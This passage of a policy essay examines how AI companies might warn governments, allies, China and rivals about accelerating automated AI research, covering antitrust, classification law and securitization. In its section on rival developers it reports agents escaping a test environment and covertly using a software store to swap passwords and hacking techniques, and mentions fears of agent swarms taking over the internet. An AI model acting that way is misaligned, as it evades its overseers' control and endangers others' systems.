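American officials also shared their Ukraine intelligence with China, hoping that it would restrain Russia. The New York Times reported that Chinese officials rejected the warnings over about three months and, according to American intelligence, passed some of the information to Russia. Anyone considering notifying a rival government should expect it to use the information for its own purposes.

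But China might already know much of what an acceleration warning would contain. Anthropic and METR have published their main conclusions, and Chinese developers can watch American models improve. The remaining secrets are mostly about how the companies achieve those improvements, and spies may learn some of these too. When Truman told Joseph Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the atomic programme from his agents.

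In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before it was ready, so that the countries could discuss controlling it together. They refused. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have cooperated, but refusing did not keep the bomb secret from him, and it lost whatever goodwill an early approach might have gained.

A government can also give notice without revealing its technology. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other at least 24 hours ahead when and where they would launch long-range missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. They did not have to explain how the missiles worked. A government could similarly tell its allies that AI research had accelerated, what it was doing in response and whom to call with questions.

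China was not part of the G7 talks, so the natural place for such a message is Washington's dialogue with Beijing on AI. The two governments held their first formal talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. Chatham House says shared AI risks may require arrangements such as emergency backchannels, though it expects rivalry to make agreement difficult.

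The main danger of notifying China is that it would respond by speeding up. This is more likely if the message contains only a boast about American progress than if it includes a proposal with terms both countries can verify. Verification technology is still immature, and IFP wants the government and industry to start by building prototypes. Until the technology works, notifying China could reduce the chance of panic or miscalculation, but it would be a poor basis for a mutual slowdown.

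A government should deliver this message to China, after telling its allies. A company that secretly approached Beijing could break export law and would struggle to convince Washington that its motives were good. Allies would have good reason to object if China learned before they did, especially allies whose factories and export controls would have to support any agreement.

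## Should rival developers be told, and may they be?

Other AI companies can respond to an acceleration warning sooner than any government, because they can slow their own research without waiting for a law. But they could also speed up. A company that learns a competitor has automated much of its research might see a shared danger, or it might take the news as proof that automation works and spend more on it before the competitor gets too far ahead.

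### What competitors would learn

The effect of telling rivals depends largely on what the message contains. If a company said only that its research was speeding up, the leading American developers would learn little unless the pace had suddenly jumped, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already published figures. But even a bare fact can help a competitor. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published how it had trained it. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but after o1 came out it knew the idea could work.

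The case for secrecy is much stronger for the methods behind a speed-up, because they would help a competitor go faster but do little to help it slow down. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's evidence. The main argument for sharing the methods is that a single company with automated research could gain the kind of exclusive power that worries Davidson and colleagues. But sharing would also give more companies the means to start an acceleration they could not control, and outside auditors can examine the methods with less risk.

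Safety problems are the easiest thing to share. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Clark's *Import AI 468* relays OpenAI's later disclosure of how this happened. The agents had found that they could write files to an internal software store, and they used it as a message board to exchange passwords and hacking techniques. Other developers can check their own systems for similar message boards without making their models more capable.

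In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. He fears that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

These categories can overlap. If a company warns that a training technique makes models deceptive, it also reveals that it uses the technique, and perhaps that the technique works well. The company might have to describe only the symptoms to competitors and give the full explanation to an auditor.

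### When would competitors slow down?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses an economic model to study when companies in a dangerous race would restrain themselves. In the model, two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

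A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its competitor's improves. If both race, each company's profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. Both therefore do at least as well by pacing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by pacing. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual risk does, which can grow over time. If racing would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, pacing costs each company 10 percentage points of growth. It therefore pays if the effective hazard is at least 10% a year.

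Even then, a company might gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is stable when the hazard is low and pacing when it is high. In between, either can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

An acceleration warning could lead rival companies to slow down or speed up. Evidence that automated research is hard to control would raise their estimate of the danger, while evidence that it is very profitable would raise their estimate of the reward. A company that hopes its competitors will slow down should therefore include the safety evidence with any growth figure it sends them.

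Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its competitor responds, which makes cheating more attractive. But openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop permanently but learn only after a delay that a competitor has stopped, and that each suspect the other might never stop. If trust is very low, they race until disaster, whereas two rational companies will almost certainly stop if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, shortening the delay can at first make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for the other to stop.

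Both models assume that there are only two companies, that the two agree on how dangerous the technology is, and that only the leader's progress creates risk. But helping a weaker developer catch up could add another source of accidents, and companies that disagree about the danger could react to the same warning in opposite ways. The models are more useful for showing what a warning needs than for predicting what companies will do.

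Verification seems to be one of those needs, and Clark concludes something similar. Amodei has proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who worked with several companies could confirm that each was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing any company's methods to the others.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

Leaders of the AI companies have said repeatedly that they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

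On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter on pacing automated AI development that called for an international effort with US government support. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor.

The signatories did not promise to slow down, and they said "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company from doing so alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern extends to these companies' leaders, but weaker evidence of a staff revolt.

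In his 12 September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk responded favourably the same day.

Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join an industry pact, Hoffman (2026) reports in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. But on 29 September, Zuckerberg joined leaders from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia in signing a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings to set safety standards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.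 A company can use those meetings to warn the others that AI development is accelerating, although the accord sets no limit on speed.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. A voluntary delay is more convincing than a promise because the company gives something up. It may also be the opportunity a competitor was waiting for, and *Racing to Ruin* examines whether that competitor then slows down or tries to overtake.

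### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal without that analysis. A promise between competitors to improve their products more slowly could look like an agreement to limit output.

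A safety motive is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would have to explain why their case was different.

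The legal risk also depends on what the companies share. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A report of escaped agents resembles cyber threat information. Sharing research plans and release dates is riskier, because competitors could use them to coordinate.

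Amodei recognised the problem in his September essay. He wrote that the government need not join discussions between companies, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin work on safety. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that his policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said OpenAI had been working with the two companies for several weeks.

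On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

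That reading can be challenged. Amodei said some coordination would need government support, which suggests he had not already agreed to it, and praising a proposal does not amount to promising to carry it out. But Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work gives the plaintiffs something more concrete to investigate. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing the pace of research with competitors, in public or in private.

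Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by warning the government and letting officials decide what to tell its competitors.

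An exemption faces strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A narrower proposal may have better prospects. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July to exempt only the sharing of threat information (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

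In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance. One noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described.

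These letters often take months, which would be too slow for an urgent warning. But the government can move faster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

More seriously, a business review letter does not stop private lawsuits. The subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved everything the companies did. The White House accord also offers little protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from officials did not excuse price-fixing by oil companies. Full protection would generally need a law from Congress, and even that would not bind other countries. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that Europe has nobody to ask for a similar waiver.

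The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options leave companies more legal room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for sharing news of a dangerous flaw, but much less certain for agreeing to limit the speed of AI development.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The leading companies already have a channel for some of this information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about three subjects:

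- vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

A report about escaped agents would fit this agreement fairly well, but a warning that AI development is speeding up would fit less easily. Members could treat automated AI research as a capability of concern, though the agreement focuses mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and was not designed for negotiating how fast members should develop AI.

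The Forum also leaves out important competitors. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belonged to it when its members signed the agreement. A warning sent only through the Forum could lead its members to be careful while companies outside it carried on as before.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The computer industry has tried telling companies before governments. On 1 June 2017, a researcher at Google told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. Processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next, and wrong guesses left traces that a malicious program could use to steal passwords and other secrets. Spectre affected almost every modern processor, while Meltdown mainly affected Intel's.

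The chip designers told large companies that could help fix the flaws, including Microsoft and Amazon, and planned to tell the public on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Google's report. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, an operating system whose code is public, and the news site The Register published a story on 2 January. The companies confirmed the flaws the next day.

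Many others learned of the flaws along with the public, including the developers of OpenBSD and smaller cloud companies such as DigitalOcean and Joyent. The largest cloud companies had by then been working on repairs for months. Some of the smaller ones set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do.

The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, also found out from the news. So did the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that normally helps companies handle such flaws. The center first advised people to replace their processors, then changed its advice to installing updates. It might have avoided that confusion if the companies had consulted it earlier.

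The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, about the flaws before it told the US government. Intel had a practical reason to involve major customers, and there is no public evidence that China used the flaws. Still, the Chinese government could have learned of a weakness in American government computers before Washington did.

On 24 January 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven companies, including Intel, Google and Microsoft. They asked who had proposed the secrecy, when the companies had told the two emergency teams, and whether anyone had considered the effect on critical infrastructure and on the companies left out. Intel replied that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws, and Google said it had let the chip designers decide whether to tell the government. At a Senate hearing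 that July, Senator Bill Nelson said the Chinese government had highly likely known.

The secrecy did some good, because many users had repairs available when the news broke and there were no known attacks in the meantime. Competitors warned of an acceleration would have nothing to repair, but they could use months of private knowledge of the industry's direction to buy computing power or hire researchers.

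The case more closely resembles a safety problem that several AI developers share. Those developers need to hear about the problem quickly, but a company can tell CAISI and UK AISI on the same day, much as Anthropic briefed US officials before it announced Project Glasswing. Government experts could then warn any smaller developers the company had forgotten or preferred not to help.

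## Can a warning to government be classified?

A company that warns CAISI about its own research may worry that officials will classify the warning and forbid the company to repeat it. American law rarely lets officials classify what a company found out by itself, though a government contract can change that. Officials can often classify what the government writes about the company's research.

### What officials can classify

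Presidents set most American secrecy rules by executive order. Under Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official can classify information only if it meets four conditions.

1. The official has the authority to classify. The president, the vice president and certain agency heads have this authority and can delegate it in writing.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it or controls it.
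3. The information belongs to one of eight categories, such as military plans, or scientific and economic matters "relating to the national security".
4. The official can describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

A warning that AI research is speeding up could easily meet the third condition and perhaps the fourth. It would usually fail the second, because the laboratory produced the information for itself. Sending a copy to an agency such as CAISSI does not change this, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and CAISSI did not originate the laboratory's figures.

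The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. When there is significant doubt about whether something needs to be secret, they must leave it unclassified. But under the order, this rule gives nobody a right to challenge the decision in court, so its effect depends on officials following it.

### Laws that apply to private information

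The Atomic Energy Act is one of two older laws that can make a private person's own work secret. It created a category called "restricted data", which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. This information is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from public textbooks would have created a secret, even if no official had decided to classify it. No similar law exists for AI, so a warning would be restricted data only if it contained nuclear secrets.

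The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies mainly to patent applicants. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, according to a notice in the *Federal Register* (2025). An inventor who discloses the invention before the government withdraws the order can go to prison.

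At the end of September 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data. The office had issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. A speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, gave a more recent total of 6,543. Only 18 of the orders issued in fiscal year 2025 covered inventions in which the government had no stake.

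The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called secrecy orders against private inventors constitutionally suspect because they are a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. In 2013, the Federation knew of no inventor who had challenged an order in court on those grounds. Public protest has sometimes led the government to withdraw orders. In 1978, the Patent Office issued orders on two privately developed encryption devices, one by the computer scientist George Davida, and withdrew both later that year.

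An AI company can mostly avoid this law by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. The law would not cover a figure for the pace of research, because such a figure is not an invention.

### What happens to a laboratory's memo

Suppose a laboratory with no government contracts sends CAISSI a memo reporting that its research is moving three times as fast as in the spring, with an annex explaining the training method responsible. The table shows how the law would normally treat the memo and other documents that might follow.

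| Document | Can officials classify it? | Can the laboratory publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's memo and data | Normally no | Yes |
| CAISSI's assessment of the memo | Yes, if disclosure would harm national security | Not if it is classified |
| The laboratory's score on the NSA's secret hacking test | Probably | Not if it is classified |
| A government comparison of several laboratories | Yes, even if each figure is unclassified | Only its own figure |
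| Research done under a classified contract | Yes | Only with the agency's approval |

CAISSI can keep the memo from the public without classifying it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records but exempts confidential business information. Officials who leak a company's trade secrets can also face prosecution. A journalist who can't get the memo from CAISSI might still get it from the laboratory.

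Comparing several laboratories matters most for judging an acceleration, and the public still lacks good evidence of a speed-up across the industry. A government could produce that evidence by collecting figures from every laboratory. It could then classify the evidence, even if each laboratory remained free to publish its own number, because Obama's order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new and harmful.

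Under a contract, a laboratory's research can count as produced "for" the government. If the laboratory believes that work under the contract should be secret, it must protect the work and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Under the federal security rules for contractors, the government can classify work done outside a classified contract only if the work includes secrets the laboratory had received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A laboratory should therefore keep its own measurements of research speed out of any project the Pentagon pays for.

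An engineer with a security clearance promises not to disclose the secrets that officials share, but can still discuss what the laboratory measured itself. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to keep separate. If an official tells the engineer that a Chinese laboratory is also accelerating, the engineer may become afraid to discuss acceleration at all. The laboratory can reduce this problem by writing its public statement before anyone attends a secret briefing and having someone without a clearance present it.

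### *United States v. Progressive*

A US court once stopped a magazine from publishing information that its writer had gathered without access to secrets. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had used public documents, interviews and official tours of weapons factories.

The Energy Department learned about the article before publication, partly because the magazine asked it to check technical details. The department said the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. When the editors refused, the government sued.

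Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, but Warren saw two important differences. The Pentagon Papers were mostly history, while Morland's article might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The Atomic Energy Act also expressly allowed the government to ask for such an order. Warren feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

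The ban lasted six months. During that time, a researcher found reports with similar details on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. On 16 September, a small Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur weapons researcher, that revealed much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day because there was no longer a secret to protect. *The Progressive* published the article in November, and no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

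A government trying to stop an acceleration warning would have a weaker case, because no law like the Atomic Energy Act covers AI. It would have to persuade a judge that publication would almost certainly cause direct and immediate harm, and a statement that research has tripled in speed would probably not meet that standard. The annex on the training method is closer to Morland's article. A judge who could not assess the danger independently might be as reluctant as Warren to overrule officials who said it was grave.

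### The testing framework of August 2026

The government kept an important AI document secret in 2026, but officials had written it themselves. Executive Order 14409 had asked for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before their release. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that White House staff showed the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

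Some companies had also helped shape it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running certain product tests without government interference, and the White House agreed.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes what leaked after the meeting. The framework covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either term. Officials asked companies to submit models nearly ready to launch. During the review, the companies would hold the models in secure environments, log all access and limit their own employees' use.

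Those limits could briefly slow automated research, because a company's staff might lose access to its best model for up to 30 days. But a company could use the model internally for months and submit it only when it was ready to launch. The framework would therefore do little to reveal an acceleration while it was happening.

### The official reasons for secrecy

Officials initially suggested that the framework was not classified. One told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two other defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document was still changing.

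Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October, the government refused to release any part of 30 further records, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). It refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

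The government gave three legal grounds for withholding the framework. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protected the document, and that the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice covered it.

The first ground is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because that FOIA exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials may classify a document after someone has requested it, but Obama's order requires them to consider each document separately, with an agency head or another designated senior official taking part in the work or directing it. It is unclear when the framework was classified. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) calls for a classified process for testing hacking ability, but does not say that the wider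 framework should be classified.

Of the 30 records, 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. The government said it had drawn the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Company information therefore ended up in government records that officials say are classified. The public could no longer learn from the government who had received early access, but this does not show that the companies lost the right to name their own customers.

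### Secret questions and secret rules

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours technological progress, accepted that officials might need to classify the test itself, but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Schools similarly publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the exam questions secret.

AI developers could train a model on leaked test questions, which would make its score meaningless. A detailed hacking test could also help criminals improve their own systems. Neither danger applies to rules about which models need testing, which agency decides, how long it has to decide, or how a company can appeal. The qualifying score is a harder case, because a developer might aim just below it.

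Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that secrecy kept the public from judging the quality of the tests or seeing who was shaping the framework, the institute reports. Her first objection is harder to answer, because publishing the rules would not show whether the tests measured the right abilities. The government could let independent experts with security clearances examine the test questions and publish a general verdict on them.

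Nolan reports that smaller laboratories and open-source developers objected because they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies. Stan (2026) makes a similar argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, so the details did not go only to large companies. But companies that were not invited could not prepare for the rules because they had not seen them.

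In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They included the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, which rarely agree on regulation. The coalition accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. Even OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had asked for "defined criteria, timelines, and a process", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

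The case for open rules is even stronger for acceleration warnings. A rule might require a company to tell CAISSI when AI leads a quarter of its research. Publishing that rule would let employees and journalists notice when a company had probably passed that threshold without reporting it, and it would not help a hacker.

### Does publishing first prevent secrecy?

Publishing before briefing the government gives a company strong practical protection. Officials can't take back a figure that thousands of people have copied, and the *Progressive* case collapsed for that reason. Publication also puts the figure beyond most export controls, which officials might otherwise use to stop the company from sharing it with foreigners.

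But publication protects only what the company has already published. A warning about acceleration depends on a trend, and a company that published its figures in October could stop in November because it had signed a contract or officials had asked it to. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June after a government request, and a company with valuable federal contracts might agree just as easily to stop publishing. Classification law would not protect the public from that, because the company's silence would be voluntary.

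Publication also does not oblige the government to be open. Under Obama's order, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify a secret. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House told federal employees that the cables were still classified and they should not read them on ordinary work computers. Officials might be unable to discuss their own assessment of an acceleration even after the public had read about it.

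A company can get most of the benefit of publishing without releasing everything. It could release the headline figure, how it measured the figure and how uncertain it is, while keeping the training method private. If it wants to brief officials first, it could give a dated copy of its public statement to an outside auditor, with instructions to publish it after a week. This would give officials time to prepare and make it harder for the company to give in to pressure to stay silent.

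### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy also makes the government's own claims harder to trust. Outside analysts were able to test METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, and they got a lower figure when they added models from other laboratories. If an official announced that classified tests showed research had doubled in speed, outside analysts could not test that claim.

The American case for war with Iraq in 2002 shows that the public version of a classified assessment can leave out important information. The public version of one intelligence assessment said that most specialists thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and that some disagreed. Only the classified version showed that the dissenters included the Energy Department, whose experts knew the most about uranium centrifuges. After the invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes were probably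 for rockets.

The concern about expertise also applies to AI testing. CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for setting up the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Its remaining staff may do excellent work, but outside researchers would normally help catch their mistakes.

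FOIA is too slow to solve this problem. The request backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and a simple request to the Education Department took an average of 171 days, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. If AI progress became ten times faster, nearly five years of progress at today's rate would happen during that wait.

Obama's order offers a quicker remedy. When only a small part of a document is classified, officials should, where practicable, put that part in an annex and leave the rest unclassified. CAISSI could publish its estimate of how fast research was moving, explain how it reached that estimate and say whether any of its experts disagreed. It could keep the training methods and foreign intelligence in the annex.

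## Does an early warning to government lead to securitization or nationalization?

Classification limits what people may say about a company's research. A government that took a private warning seriously could go further and restrict the research, or take control of the company. If that were the usual result, a company would have a good reason to delay warning officials.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

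The theory of securitization comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something they value, and that ordinary politics cannot deal with it. The theory explains only how people come to treat a danger as a matter of survival, whether or not the danger is real. According to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, the book compared declaring a threat to making a promise or naming a ship, because in each case saying the words changes the situation.

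The table applies the theory to a private warning that AI research is speeding up.

| Element | Meaning | In a private acceleration warning |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | The person who declares the threat | A company executive, or an official who passes the warning on |
| Referent object | What the speaker says is in danger | The banking system, the American lead over China, or humanity |
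| Audience | The people who must accept the claim | A few officials at first, and perhaps Congress and the public later |
| Extraordinary measures | Steps people would normally reject | Secret orders, compulsory work for the government, or seizure |

A company can warn the government without securitizing the issue. The 1998 book uses the term "functional actor" for someone who strongly affects an issue without calling it a threat, such as a company that pollutes. An AI developer that gives CAISI a table of research speeds is still a functional actor. If a White House official reads the table and tells the president that the country's survival is at stake, the official has made the securitizing move, and the company may have no chance to object.

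The referent object, meaning who or what is said to be threatened, affects how governments respond. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies securitization theory to AI, draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears. He argued that governments failed to remove the existential threats of the 20th century because they saw these threats more as dangers to their own nations than to humanity. Governments have reason to agree on limits with their rivals if the danger is to humanity, but to get ahead of them if it is to the nation. A warning that AI development is speeding up could support either response.

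The wording of a warning may also affect how a government responds. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 25 statements about AI from government agencies, technical organisations and the media. Some describe a threat from particular adversaries, which helps to justify extraordinary measures, while others describe a risk that ordinary regulation could reduce. A company that wants regulation could therefore report what it measured, how uncertain the result is and which safeguards it wants. But the study does not show that careful wording changes what governments do.

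### Can a few officials be the audience?

In the theory, declaring a threat is only an attempt at securitization until an audience accepts it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought that in a democracy somebody must at some point make the case in public, so a secret briefing for six officials does not seem to count. But they also allowed that officials need not argue the case each time for subjects a society has long accepted as urgent, such as defence or, in the Netherlands, sea dikes. If officials can present AI research as a defence matter, they may not need to persuade anyone new.

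Other scholars have defined the audience more loosely. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) includes legislatures, the public and "relevant stakeholders", and notes that security agencies can use classification to control how others understand a threat. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq distinguished between formal support from a body able to authorise a measure and moral support from the wider public.

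Under Balzacq's distinction, a small secret audience for a warning is enough when existing law already lets its members act. In June, one cabinet secretary's letter was enough to take Anthropic's newest models offline. The same few people could neither approve the money to buy a company nor make its researchers keep working, so a full takeover would need much wider acceptance.

Securitization can also happen without a dramatic announcement. Later scholars, often called the Paris School, argued that it frequently works through routine paperwork and surveillance. The secret tests, security clearances and lists of approved customers that appeared in 2026 fit this description well. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and argues that each turns its fears about AI into policy through its existing institutions. In the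 United States, those include export controls and military purchasing.

### The steps from influence to ownership

A government's influence over a company usually begins with a contract. Like any customer, the government can ask for changes to a product and take its business elsewhere if the company refuses.

A supply-chain designation is harsher. It labels a company a security risk, on the grounds that its products could allow spying or sabotage, and lets the Pentagon keep those products out of defence work. The company does not have to change anything, but it may lose other customers who sell to the military.

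The Defense Production Act goes further still, because it lets the president give companies orders. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes several powers that could apply to an AI company:

- The government can demand information. President Joe Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that has since been rescinded.
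- It can move its own orders to the front of the queue, which it does regularly.
- It can make a company accept a contract, or decide how the company's materials, services and facilities are shared out. Presidents have rarely used the power to allocate resources since the Korean War.

The first of these could make acceleration warnings compulsory without giving officials any control over the research. The last is the most forceful and the least certain, because it is unclear whether the act lets the government demand a product that a company does not already sell. Claude might still count as the same product if a contract's restrictions on it were dropped, but retraining the model to remove its safeguards would look much more like making a new one. Forcing the company to retrain it could also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts treat training as a form of expression. Demanding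 an internal research model that a company has never sold would raise similar questions.

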